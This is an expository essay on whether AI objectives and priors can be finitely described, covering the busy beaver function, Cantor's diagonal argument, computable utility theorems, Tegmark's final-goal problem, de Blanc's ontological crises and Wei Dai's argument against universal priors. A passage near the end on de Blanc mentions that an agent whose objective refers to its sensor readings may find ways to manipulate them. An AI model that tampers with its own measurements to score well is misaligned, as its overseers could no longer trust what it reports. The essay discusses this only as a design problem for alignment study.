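Defenders of Rayo's number can appeal to second-order logic. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) describes an argument that the continuum hypothesis is definitely true or false because the second-order axioms determine enough of the structure of sets to settle it. The usual objection is that this argument is circular, since second-order logic refers to "all collections" and so assumes we already know what they are. Florio and Incurvati (2019) find that second-order logic depends less on set theory, or at least less damagingly, if we don't use sets to explain what its variables stand for. That helps the defenders, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that "all collections" has a definite meaning. BB(n) is easier to defend, because anyone who accepts that a computation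 either ends or doesn't can accept its definition.

### An agent whose payoff is BB(100)

Suppose an agent that wants paperclips is offered BB(100) of them. One sentence is enough to state the payoff, and a fairly short program prints it by running the winning 100-state machine and counting the steps. The machine has 200 instructions of less than nine bits each, or about 1,730 bits in all, and the code that runs it has a fixed length. BB(100) is therefore computable in the strict sense, as every whole number is, even though the function BB is not.

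The agent can't use this program, because it doesn't know which of about 4 × 10⁵²⁰ machines runs longest before halting. With unlimited time and memory, it could run them all in parallel and record the longest run that had ended. The record would eventually reach BB(100), but the agent would have no general way to tell when it had. It might not be able to prove the value either. Since 100 is between 6 and 215, nobody knows whether the value of BB(100) can be proved in ZF, and if Aaronson's conjecture about BB(20) is right, it can't be.

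The agent can still compare BB(100) with many other payoffs, as bets like those in Wei Dai's argument require. It can prove that BB(100) is larger than BB(99) and 3↑↑↑3. Even a one-in-a-googol chance of BB(100) paperclips has a higher expected number of paperclips than a certain 3↑↑↑3. The agent can also prove that BB(100) is larger than the smallest counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, if there is one, because the number of steps the 25-state machine would need to find the counterexample is larger than the counterexample itself.

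The agent may be unable to make other comparisons. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), Aaronson lists as an open problem whether we can prove that BB(n + 1) is greater than 2^BB(n) for every large enough n. If the agent had to choose between BB(100) paperclips and 2^BB(99) paperclips, the rule "more is better" would determine which it should prefer, but the agent might have no way to find out which number is larger.

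## Counting outcomes against descriptions

Every whole number has a name, even if nobody can work out which numeral a name like "BB(100)" stands for. Outcomes that never end are a harder case because there are more endless histories than finite texts. Whether this means that some histories have no description depends on the language of the descriptions.

### Cantor's diagonal proof

A set is countable if all its members can be put in a numbered list, which may be endless. Finite texts in a fixed alphabet are countable, because we can list the one-letter texts alphabetically, then the two-letter texts, and so on. With 26 letters, "a" is number 1, "aa" is number 27 and "cat" is number 2,074. Every text gets a number because only finitely many others come before it.

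Endless histories are not countable. Suppose an agent watches a light forever and records 1 at each step when the light is on and 0 when it is off. Georg Cantor's diagonal proof starts from any list of such histories, for example one that begins:

- history 1: 0 0 0 0 …
- history 2: 1 1 1 1 …
- history 3: 0 1 0 1 …
- history 4: 1 0 0 1 …

History 1 has 0 as its first entry, history 2 has 1 as its second, history 3 has 0 as its third and history 4 has 1 as its fourth. If we change each of these entries and continue down the list in the same way, we get a history that begins 1 0 1 0. It differs from every history n at step n, so it isn't on the list. Adding it at the top doesn't help, because the same procedure then produces another missing history. No list can contain all the endless histories, so the set of them is uncountable.

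Histories that end don't cause this problem, since a record of a million steps is itself a text of a million symbols.

*Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory* (Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz, 2011) discusses the same argument for real numbers and calls it the math-tea argument, because one might hear it over tea in a mathematics department. Hamkins's eight-year-old son replied that if someone told him any number, he would tell them a description of it. His reply doesn't refute the argument, but a rule works in much the same way. It applies to whatever outcome it is given, so it can assign a value even to a history that has no description.

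### Matching texts with histories

Cantor's proof requires a list of histories, but we have a list of texts. To get a list of histories from it, we need a way to match each text with the history it describes.

Set theory can match each formula of arithmetic to the history it describes. A formula describes a history if it is true of exactly those step numbers at which the light is on. Because set theory can define truth for arithmetic, it can also define a history in which the light is on at step n if and only if the nth formula on the list is false of n. No arithmetical formula describes this history, because the nth formula gives the wrong result at step n. The math-tea argument therefore works for arithmetic and produces an example of a history that arithmetic cannot describe, but the definition just given describes that history in set theory.

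Hamkins and colleagues accept the argument for any fixed structure that is a set and has a countable language. They object to applying it to definitions that refer to the whole universe of sets. They consider models of ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice. A model is a collection of objects, with a relation that serves as "is a member of", in which all the axioms are true. They call a model pointwise definable if every object in it can be defined without parameters. This means the definition can't rely on names already attached to particular objects, so π can't be defined as "the value of the symbol π". If ZFC is consistent, such models exist, and every real number and every endless history in them has a definition.

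To build a model of ZFC in which every set has a definition, one starts with a model that has a definable ordering of all its sets, in which every nonempty definable collection has a first member. If ZFC has a model at all, it has one like this. One then discards every set that has no definition. The remaining sets still satisfy the axioms, because whenever a true statement about them requires some further set to exist, the first suitable set in the ordering has a definition and was therefore kept. Each definition also still picks out the same set as before, so every set in the new model has a definition.

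Each of the model's histories has its own finite text, even though Cantor's theorem is true in the model and its histories are therefore uncountable there. These facts are consistent because "uncountable" in the model means only that no list belonging to the model contains all of its histories. Counted from outside, the model has countably many objects, so a complete list of its histories exists, but that list is not one of the model's objects.

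The model can't contain the match between texts and histories either, since the match would produce the missing list. As with Rayo's number, the obstacle is Tarski's theorem, and *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory* (Hamkins, 2022) gives a short proof. The text "the continuum hypothesis is true, and x has no members" defines the empty set if the hypothesis is true, and nothing if it is false. Any other sentence can take the hypothesis's place, so a formula for "defines" would give us a formula for "true", which the theorem rules out.

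The math-tea argument can't be an ordinary proof from the axioms of ZFC, because such a proof would also have to work in the pointwise definable models, where its conclusion is false. This doesn't prove that every history in the real universe of sets has a definition. Someone who believes in a single, definite universe of sets can add a word for "true in set theory" to the language and allow it in the axioms for forming sets. The match between definitions and histories then becomes definable, and some histories have no definition in the old language. But the argument never produces a history that no language can describe, because the diagonal proof defines one of those histories in the new language, and the same obstacle prevents us from repeating the argument there.

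A history can also gain a definition when the universe around it grows. Hamkins proves that every countable model of ZF sits inside a larger, pointwise definable model in which the old sets keep exactly the members they had. He builds the larger model in stages. Each stage makes one more ordinal definable as the last entry on a certain finite list, and later stages do not change that list. Once every ordinal has a definition, every set has one too, by its position in a definable ordering. Hamkins asks whether our universe might be extended in this way, which nobody inside it could check.

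### More objectives than texts

The same counting argument applies to objectives. Suppose the outcomes are whole numbers, so that every outcome has a numeral, and an objective only has to sort them into good and bad. Each way of sorting them is an infinite sequence of labels, one for each number. These sequences have the same form as histories of the light, so there are uncountably many of them, even though the outcomes are countable.

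So no programming language can express every sorting. To construct a sorting that a given language can't express, we can list all its programs and call the number n good unless the nth program, given n as input, prints "good" and halts. No program sorts every number correctly, because the nth program gives either the wrong verdict on n or none at all. Such sortings are common. If we sorted each number by tossing a fair coin, the chance of agreeing with a given program on the first n numbers would be 1 in 2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Because there are only countably many programs, the chance of agreeing with any of them on every number is also zero.

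In pointwise definable models, every sorting of the whole numbers and every utility function has a definition. So although we can prove that some preferences can't be written as programs or as formulas of arithmetic, we can't prove that some have no description in any language.

These difficulties disappear when the number of outcomes is finite. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to sort 300 outcomes into good and bad, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but only 2²⁹⁰ − 1 texts shorter than 290 bits. Even if each of these texts described a different sorting, they would describe fewer than one sorting in 1,024. Yet nine bits are enough to name any single outcome, since 2⁹ is 512.

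A table with one bit per outcome can record any sorting in exactly 300 bits. For more than 99.9% of sortings, then, no description in a language chosen in advance is more than ten bits shorter than the table. Someone who has already seen the sorting could invent a language in which "x" stands for it, but the dictionary for that language would have to contain the 300 verdicts.

Finer distinctions between outcomes take more bits to describe. There are about 2²⁰⁴¹ ways to rank the same 300 outcomes from best to worst without ties, so most rankings need about 2,000 bits. The number of outcomes matters even more. If an outcome consists of the answers to thirty yes-or-no questions, there are about 1.07 billion outcomes, each with a thirty-bit name. Almost every way to sort them into good and bad takes about 1.07 billion bits (134 megabytes) to describe.

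A typical sorting takes so long to describe because it looks like a series of coin tosses. It might put 17 paperclips under good, 18 under bad and 19 under good for no reason. The count is not evidence that anyone's actual preferences are like this.

### From preferences to utility functions

Economists describe an agent's values either as a preference, which ranks any two outcomes, or as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. If a program can compare any two outcomes, can a program always compute a matching utility function? If not, writing objectives as utility functions would exclude some preferences that a program can compute.

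A finite objective can refer to every outcome if the outcomes are whole numbers. The objective can be a program that gives outcome 1 a utility of ½. If a later outcome ties with an earlier one, the program gives it the same utility. Otherwise, it picks the utility halfway between those of the nearest earlier outcomes above and below, using 1 if there is none above and 0 if there is none below. So if outcome 2 is better than outcome 1, it gets ¾, and if outcome 3 falls between them, it gets ⅝. To compute the utility of outcome 500, the program only has to compare the first 500 outcomes with each other.

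Quantities such as liters of water are harder because they can have endless digits. Amounts that agree for a million digits may differ at the next one, so in general no program can confirm that two amounts are equal. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, study preferences over bundles of goods in which every amount is a computable real number. They call a preference computable if some program confirms that one bundle is better than another whenever it is, though the program may run forever when it isn't. They prove that every computable preference has a computable utility function and every computable utility function represents a computable preference.

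Their proof never has to establish that two bundles tie. Unless the agent is indifferent between all bundles, a program can produce an endless list of bundles with these properties:

- no two bundles on the list tie;
- whenever one bundle is better than another, some bundle on the list lies strictly between them;
- every bundle on the list has something better than it and something worse.

The program then assigns the fractions between 0 and 1 to the listed bundles, with larger fractions for better bundles. To find the utility of a new bundle, it compares the bundle with more and more of the list, running all the comparisons in parallel. Each bundle it confirms to be better gives an upper limit on the utility, and each bundle it confirms to be worse gives a lower limit. If the limits are 0.41 and 0.43, the utility is known to within 0.02, and the program can continue until the gap is as small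 as required.

Bridges and Richman (1991) had already published *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem on the existence of a utility function*. "Recursive" here means computable, and the theorem is the economist Gérard Debreu's classical result that a suitably continuous preference has a utility function. The exact definitions matter because the negative result and the positive one must rest on different assumptions.

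Richter and Wong's definition also excludes some preferences that are easy to state. A program that confirms a preference has read only finitely many digits, so its answer must stay the same under small enough changes to either bundle. Suppose an agent always prefers the safer bundle and, when two bundles are exactly equally safe, prefers the one with more money. A tiny change in safety could reverse this second preference, so no program can confirm it. The problem would not arise if safety were measured in whole points.

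A computable utility function doesn't guarantee that a program can find the best option. Richter and Wong cite known examples in which no affordable bundle of goods with computable amounts has the highest utility. They prove that a computable best choice always exists if any blend of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two.

Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, extends the positive result to gambles, which matters for agents that maximize expected value. The method is similar to the one for bundles, but probabilities set the limits. A bad reference outcome is given a utility of 0 and a good one a utility of 1. If an agent prefers a third outcome to a gamble with a 40% chance of the good outcome and a 60% chance of the bad one, but prefers the gamble when the chance of the good outcome is 45%, the third outcome's utility is between 0.40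 and 0.45. Lopez-Wild proves that if the preference is computable in a suitable sense and obeys the usual axioms of expected utility, the utility function is computable too. He proves the converse only for a restricted class of outcome spaces and leaves the general case open.

### Whether the missing preferences matter

One objection is that nobody can hold the missing preferences anyway, because a brain or a computer has finite storage, so whatever preferences it contains already have a finite description. In *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, Richter and Wong state the principle that an agent can't use a preference it can't compute, or one it can't define. They find that many classical theorems of economics, including the existence of utility functions, hold whether agents are restricted to what they can compute or to what they can define. Prices at which supply matches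 demand still exist under the definability restriction, but may not exist under the computability restriction.

The reply is convincing for preferences that have no finite description, but less so for preferences that have a short description but that no program can evaluate. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski asks "what would it even mean for a computable agent to have non-computable preferences?" and argues that requiring computability is more restrictive than it looks. In his example, an agent gets 10 units of utility for pushing a button at any time. A program that halts has read only finitely many steps of a history, so it can't distinguish a history in which the agent never pushes the button from one in which it pushes the button after the program stops reading. But the agent can easily store the sentence "push the button at some point", and most people would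 say they understand it.

We could make this objective computable by discounting, so that a push at step t is worth 10 × 0.99ᵗ. If the agent hasn't pushed within 1,000 steps, the remaining value is below 0.001, so the program can stop there with a small error. Discounting changes the preference, though, because the agent now loses value by waiting. But a preference that depends on the whole of an endless history can leave the agent with no best plan. If a push at step n were worth 10 − 1/n and never pushing were worth nothing, every push would be worse than a later one.

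Finite storage at every moment also doesn't guarantee one finite description for all time. Suppose an agent tosses a coin whenever it meets a new kind of outcome, records "good" or "bad", and never changes the verdict. Its memory is always finite, but if it keeps meeting new kinds of outcomes forever, the chance that any program could have produced all its verdicts is zero. This hardly limits someone writing its objective, though, because the agent has no preference about an outcome until it tosses the coin. The storage argument also doesn't apply if outcomes are good or bad whatever anyone prefers, since a standard of that kind needn't be stored anywhere.

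Length is a more practical worry than infinity for people who want to write down an objective. A preference that fits in memory can still be far too long to write by hand, and how much of it a designer must supply is a separate question from whether it fits. A phone can easily store 134 megabytes of arbitrary verdicts on the 1.07 billion outcomes from the earlier example, but a designer dictating one verdict per second without a break would need 34 years.

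## Tegmark's problem of a final goal for the universe

A designer could not judge even a billion outcomes one by one. The physicist Max Tegmark considers an objective for the entire future of the universe, where the outcomes are arrangements of elementary particles. He is writing about "friendly AI", an AI that protects humanity and continues to do so as it becomes far more intelligent. Much of the literature on friendly AI assumes that it would have a final goal.

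Tegmark accepts that ordinary tasks have well-defined final goals, such as winning a chess game or driving to an address legally, because their duration and setting are limited. A goal for all future life has no such limits. He writes that, leaving quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But there may be no end of time in physics, and if the particles reached the desired arrangement earlier, they typically wouldn't stay in it.

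Nobody knows which arrangement of the universe's particles would be best. A "goodness" function would have to score more than a googolplex of arrangements, and most contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience offers little guidance about how good they are. Words like "good", "meaningful" and "happy" come from our evolutionary history, and Tegmark sees no guarantee that a superintelligent AI could define them rigorously. He concludes that nobody has yet found a goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

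Tegmark's paper is a short, informal essay. The googolplex in it is the number of arrangements the function would have to evaluate. The paper contains no theorem about naming large numbers, and nothing in it shows that a finite text can't assign a value to every arrangement.

Tegmark's demand for a final arrangement is also too strong, even for winning at chess, his own example of a well-defined goal. That goal doesn't specify where the pieces should end up, because a vast number of positions satisfy the rule for checkmate. A goal for the universe could similarly rank arrangements without selecting one. Time wouldn't have to end either, since a discounted sum can give a value to an endless history.

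### How large the table would be

A table of goodness values would need more than 10^(10^100) entries. Pointing to one entry among that many requires an index of log₂(10^(10^100)) = 10¹⁰⁰ × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits.

Whether the universe could hold such an index depends on what we count as storage. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that the matter and energy in the observable universe could register about 10⁹⁰ bits. The index would need about 33 billion times as many. If gravity can store information too, Lloyd's estimate rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, which is enough for about 3 × 10¹⁹ such indexes. He warns that the larger figure is provisional because physics has no complete quantum theory of gravity.

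The table doesn't fit under either estimate. Even with one bit per entry, it would take more than 10^(10^100) bits. Spreading it over many universes of 10¹²⁰ bits each hardly helps, because dividing by 10¹²⁰ only subtracts 120 from an exponent that has 101 digits.

In an earlier essay, *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark estimated that a region the size of our observable universe has about 10^(10^115) possible states at temperatures below 10⁸ kelvin, which is far more than a googolplex. An index to one of those states would take about 3.3 × 10¹¹⁵ bits. Lloyd explains that the number of bits a physical system can register is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states it can be in. An index that can point to any state of the universe would therefore use all the bits the universe can register.

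So an agent inside the universe couldn't store the full description of a typical arrangement, let alone a table of all arrangements. It could follow a general rule without storing either, but it would have to estimate whatever feature of the arrangement the rule measures.

### Rules that cover every arrangement

Tegmark lists several quantities that someone could maximize and that he thinks can probably be defined rigorously in terms of particles. One is the fraction of all matter that is in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. Others are the universe's computational capacity, the amount of consciousness in it (on a theory that equates consciousness with a measure of integrated information), and the AI's ability to predict the future.

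Each of these is a rule that covers every arrangement. For example, the fraction of matter in human form is currently about 2 × 10⁻³¹ in our galaxy, since about 8 billion people at 70 kilograms each have a mass of 5.6 × 10¹¹ kilograms, and the Milky Way has a mass of about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms. If someone could turn all of the galaxy's mass into people, the fraction would be 1. It is 0 for all the strange arrangements with no stars, planets or people, so nobody has to consider them individually. A precise test for human form might be long, but its length would depend on what humans are like, not on how many arrangements there are.

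Tegmark objects that these rules are bad goals. The human-matter rule gives the same score to happy people and miserable ones. He objects similarly to maximizing consciousness, since 10 billion people in unbearable suffering may have more of it than 9 billion happy people. Maximizing entropy, another definable quantity, eventually leads to a uniform universe where nothing happens. These objections would be just as strong if only a hundred arrangements were possible.

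In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998), Tegmark had also observed that a whole collection is often simpler to describe than one of its members, which helps to explain why short rules can cover so much. A typical whole number n takes about log₂ n bits to specify, but a trivial program can generate all the whole numbers. Similarly, a few equations specify all the solutions for a perfect fluid in Einstein's theory of gravity, while specifying a typical one requires vast amounts of data about its starting conditions.

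The observation is correct. A program of a few lines can print every million-bit string, even though the earlier counting argument shows that almost none of those strings can be printed on its own by a program much shorter than the string.

An objective can therefore use the short description "every arrangement of the particles" to refer to a set of outcomes, most of which have no short description themselves. The values assigned to those outcomes could still take a long time to describe, because a description of arbitrary values would be about as long as a table of them. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark repeats the observation and adds that the universe can't store the description of a structure if it takes more bits than describing our observable universe. An agent likewise couldn't store an objective whose shortest description exceeded the universe's capacity.

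Tegmark used the observation to defend a bolder claim, that every mathematical structure exists physically. He argued that this collection has almost no complexity, so assuming it exists is simpler than assuming only one universe does. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) criticizes that argument, but a rule for scoring arrangements doesn't depend on it, because the rule works whether the other arrangements exist or are merely possible.

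### Endless lists

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that any agent that tried to maximize a single utility function would face more possibilities than it could handle. Suppose a paperclip maximizer tried to remove every potential obstacle to its plans. It would have to list hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and so on without end. For each obstacle, it would need a list of strategies for every circumstance, and it would have to check how the strategies interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps termites out but increases the risk of rust.

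He supports the argument with two calculations in which the possibilities are too many for any computer to examine. If a chess game has about 60 turns with 30 possible moves at each, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can be written in 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways.

This is an objection to searching for the best plan, and the goal itself remains well stated. The rule "more paperclips are better" applies to every outcome, regardless of the obstacles. It also ranks imperfect plans. An agent that deals with the ten likeliest obstacles can expect more paperclips than one that deals with none, even without a complete list. In chess, the rules for checkmate and draws fit on a page and determine the result of every finished game. Chess programs don't examine every possible game, but Tegmark (2017) writes in *Friendly AI* that readers who challenge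 a state-of-the-art program will never beat it.

Searching a huge number of options isn't always difficult. Suppose an objective gives each word in a 10,000-word vocabulary a score and values a 500-word answer by adding up the scores of its words. The best of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers is the highest-scoring word repeated 500 times, and an agent can find it by looking up 10,000 scores. The search becomes hard when the value depends on how the words fit together, as it does for answers people want.

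Heylighen acknowledges that shortcuts avoid exhaustive search, but he thinks they usually depend on knowledge of a particular domain, such as chess strategy. The one broadly applicable shortcut is to keep taking whichever step looks like an improvement. That requires a good sense of which steps are relevant, and he argues that in real intelligence, this sense can't be separated from values. If he is right, an agent with a single fixed goal might plan badly in the open world, but its goal would still assign a value to every outcome.

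Heylighen also claims that specifying a complete utility function is impossible because no computer could map and evaluate all the possible outcomes. This doesn't follow, since someone can write a rule without evaluating every outcome it covers. His better argument is that people are unaware of many of their own values and can't say exactly how to weigh the ones they know about, such as safety against sustainability. That is a serious obstacle to writing down human values, but it would remain even if the number of outcomes were small.

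Heylighen believes that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, avoid the obstacle by absorbing values from human writing. If he is right, a finite set of stored numbers can already guide choices in situations nobody listed. He denies that these values amount to one utility function, because they vary with context and can conflict. They may therefore not form an objective, if an objective must rank outcomes consistently.

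### When a goal turns out to be undefined

Tegmark's other worry would arise even in a small universe. He imagines a friendly AI whose goal is to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to increase compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there is no such thing as a soul. The text of the goal hasn't changed, but the AI can no longer use it to decide what to do. Tegmark thinks that any other goal based on our current understanding, such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life, could fail in the same way.

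Tegmark makes an exception for goals stated purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy and entropy, which he says are guaranteed to remain well defined. That seems too optimistic. The agent in de Blanc's temperature example had a purely physical goal, which was no longer well defined once quantum physics replaced the classical atoms in the agent's model. "Arrangement of particles" is also a term from a theory that a later one could replace.

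De Blanc calls such a failure an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains. His method for resolving it, which the corridor example illustrated, carries the utility function U from the old model over to the new one. It looks for a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new state's value is the average of U over that distribution, written U∘φ. If a new state maps to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and an old state worth 0 with probability 0.3, its value is 0.7.

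To choose φ, the method also looks for a function that translates in the opposite direction, and tests the two together:

1. It translates a state of the new model into the old model.
2. It uses the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. It translates the prediction back and measures how far it is from the new model's own prediction.

It runs the same test starting from the old model, and compares what the two models predict the agent will see. The best pair of functions has the smallest total mismatch. The comparison uses only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states.

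The agent in the corridor wanted to reach the right-hand end, and this goal was easy to translate because both models have a right-hand end. If it had wanted to reach the second of the four squares instead, de Blanc's figures for φ, which split the new middle square between two old ones, would give the five new squares values of 0, 1, about 0.5, 0 and 0.

De Blanc suggests that programmers could state their goal in one model they understand and have a program translate it into a family of other models before they turn the agent on. A short table and a translation rule would then cover outcomes in models the programmers never examined.

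The method has been worked out only for models with a finite number of states, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Different runs of its search can also give different answers, as they did in the corridor example, where de Blanc kept the best of ten runs.

Another difficulty is that the method always produces a translation, even when nothing in the new model corresponds to the old goal. Suppose that in the old model, an invisible toss of a fair coin decides whether a soul is saved or lost, and the result never affects anything else. Swapping "saved" and "lost" throughout the old model then changes none of its predictions, so any best translation is equally good with the two swapped. Either the method counts every soul as half saved, or it has two equally good translations that rank states differently.

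In Tegmark's version, the AI believes that going to church helps to save souls. The translation might then match a new state with full churches to an old state with many saved souls, and the AI would keep filling churches even though it no longer believes in souls. The people who set the goal might prefer the AI to give it up, or to help people in another way. Comparing the two models' predictions can't show which they would want. De Blanc doesn't claim to have settled such questions, and he recommends studying how humans reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

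An objective could avoid the crisis by referring only to the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for what happens in the world, and the agent may find a way to manipulate them.

### A finite universe, or every mathematical structure

How much an objective has to cover also depends on which outcomes are possible. Sandberg and Manheim argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that only a finite amount of value can be at stake in any decision under our current understanding of physics. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, we cannot affect regions more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. Matter as we know it will eventually decay, and after some point our present actions will make no difference to the state of the universe. That point could stand in for the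 end of time that is missing in Tegmark's problem.

They also estimate that the reachable universe can store at most about 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits. It therefore has a finite number of distinguishable states, and the best state can only be a finite number of steps better than the worst.

One objection is that some goods seem infinitely better than others. For example, someone might refuse to give up their life for any number of bananas. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent such a preference if at most M of each good can exist. If any amount of good A takes priority over B, and any amount of B takes priority over C, their formula makes each C worth 1, each B worth M + 1 and each A worth M² + 1.

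The value for A is too small. If M is 10, ten Bs are worth 110, but one A is worth only 101. Making each A worth (M + 1)², or 121, fixes this, because ten Bs and ten Cs together are worth only 120. The reply to the objection therefore still holds, and the corrected formula is another short rule that covers every possible bundle.

Gambles are harder to handle, because an agent that accepts a tiny enough chance of some prize must value the prize enormously. Sandberg and Manheim argue that an agent should ignore a probability so low that no evidence the universe could contain would convince it that the event had happened. They set the threshold at roughly 1 in e^(10^123), based on the number of quantum states of the visible universe. They admit that limiting probabilities in this way is "conceptually fraught" and that any chance of being wrong about the physics could bring back infinite expected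 value.

If value and outcomes are finite, a table could in principle list the value of every outcome, and uncountable sets of outcomes would no longer be a problem. But the table couldn't fit in the universe it describes, so the objective would still have to use a rule.

An agent that is unsure of the laws of physics may need values for universes with different laws. The widest range of possibilities is Tegmark's collection of all mathematical structures, which he calls the Level IV multiverse. The online essay *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* proposes a way to define a utility function over this multiverse, treating the structures as universes the agent might be in.

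The first difficulty is defining the collection, which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* calls "somewhat vaguely defined". The essay replaces it with the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, arguing that a sequence can encode any imaginable reality. It weights these sequences by the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to data that shorter programs produce, and bounds the utility function so that its average is finite.

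The essay's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. Small patterns called gliders move across the grid. An agent in this grid could aim to maximize gliders, with later gliders counting for less. The essay extends this goal to other universes with a code that interprets any binary sequence as a history of the grid, including histories that break the rule. The extended utility function rewards cells that follow the rule and gliders among those cells. An agent with this objective would look for places in its universe where the Game of Life is happening and try to increase the number of gliders there.

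This finite rule gives every sequence a value, including those that no program can print. But the sequences may not cover everything they are supposed to replace. Cantor showed that for every set there is a larger one, which implies that there are more mathematical structures than binary sequences. The essay argues that an agent can safely ignore the larger structures because it perceives only finitely many bits in any finite time. *Why Occam's Razor* instead claims that every structure in Tegmark's collection has a complete description in symbols and axioms, which a string of bits can encode. But one set of axioms can fit several structures, as the usual axioms for arithmetic do, so encoding the axioms may not identify a single structure.

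A commenter on the essay argued that most of the work is in writing the code that finds gliders. In a physical universe, the Game of Life might be running as software on a computer, and the code would have to recognize it there without also mistaking random noise for a Game of Life history. For human values, the essay would replace the Game of Life with an innate human model of the world, made up mostly of people, their emotions and their interactions. Someone would first have to write down that model and a way to find its people in whatever physics turns out to be true. Finding them is the translation problem that de Blanc solved only for small examples.

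## Wei Dai's argument against a universal prior

An agent that maximizes expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. The objective supplies the values, but the agent also needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. A universal prior would work well whatever the world turned out to be like. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) uses a version of the Berry paradox to argue that nobody can define such a prior.

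### The Solomonoff prior

The best-known candidate is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It applies to strings of bits, on the assumption that they can encode anything an agent might observe. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of endless fair coin tosses as its program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so

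M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p, not counting any bits the computer reads after it has printed x.

Short programs contribute most to this sum. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares endless 0s, which a two-line Python program can print, with ten 0s followed by endless 1s, for which Neth's program takes six lines. Someone who has seen ten 0s should therefore expect another 0. This prediction depends on the programming language, since a language with different basic operations can make the second sequence simpler. Priors based on different languages converge with one another as data accumulate. However, no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, and Neth points out that computable approximations to it don't always converge with one another.

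The main attraction of the Solomonoff prior, M, is a property called dominance. A prior P dominates a prior Q if there is a constant w above 0 such that P(x) is at least w × Q(x) for every x. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) presents the central theorem, that M dominates every prior whose values a program can approximate from below, including every computable prior. Such a program produces rising lower bounds that approach the value, but its output may never show how far they are from it.

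Because of dominance, a predictor based on M learns quickly. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it makes at most about 1.4ℓ mistakes on an endless sequence generated by a program of ℓ bits. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 1,400 mistakes over the whole sequence.

### A short description with almost no probability

Dai thinks that a universal prior should allow for universes that no program can simulate. His argument applies to any probability distribution P over an endless list of objects, such as the whole numbers. Let x be the first object on the list for which P(x) is less than 1/3↑↑↑3. Such an object must exist, because at most 3↑↑↑3 objects can have a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 or more without the total exceeding 1. The phrase "the least x such that P(x) is below 1/3↑↑↑3" is short. A prior that favors short descriptions shouldn't make x so improbable,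 but P does, so P isn't universal.

The phrase mentions P, so its full length includes a description of P. Suppose that description takes 10,000 bits and the rest of the phrase takes 500. If something with an ℓ-bit description should get a probability of about 2^−ℓ, x should get about 2^−10,500, which is still far larger than 1/3↑↑↑3. Dai restated the argument in a 2012 post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, where a commenter noted that it fails if P is complex enough. But such a P would be far too long to write down in our universe, and even then Dai could use a smaller threshold.

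Dai's phrase doesn't produce a contradiction, unlike the Berry phrase. If P is the Solomonoff prior, x has a short description but no short program, since a short program would give it a higher probability. x must also be too large to fit into Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ bits of storage. Any number that fits can be printed by a program that contains its digits, so its probability is at least roughly 2^−(10^120), which is far above 1/3↑↑↑3.

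### Building a prior that P doesn't dominate

Abram Demski, who took part in the 2009 discussion, asked whether the argument needs the assumption that probability depends only on description length. Dai replied with a version that uses dominance instead. It starts from any P definable at some level of Tarski's hierarchy of languages and constructs a second prior, P′:

1. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let xₙ be the first object for which P(xₙ) is less than 1/3↑↑↑n.
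2. Let P′ give xₙ a probability of 1/3ⁿ. These shares add up to ⅓ + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = ½.
3. Let P′ give every other object its old probability times a constant, chosen to make the total 1.

(If the same object comes first for several values of n, it can have all of their shares.)

P′ makes xₙ more than 3↑↑↑n / 3ⁿ times as probable as P does. This factor is about 847 billion for n = 2 and grows without limit as n increases, so no constant w satisfies the definition of dominance, and P doesn't dominate P′.

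Dai places P′ at most one level above P, and sometimes no higher than P. If a formula of arithmetic defines P, a longer formula of arithmetic defines P′, so no prior definable in arithmetic dominates all the others.

A stronger language can define a prior that dominates every prior definable in arithmetic. Hutter notes that for any countable collection of priors, a weighted average, such as half of the first plus a quarter of the second and so on, dominates every member. To average all the priors definable in arithmetic, we need to know which formulas define priors and what values they give. That requires a definition of truth for arithmetic, which set theory has. But Dai's construction also works on this average, and produces another prior definable in set theory that the average doesn't dominate.

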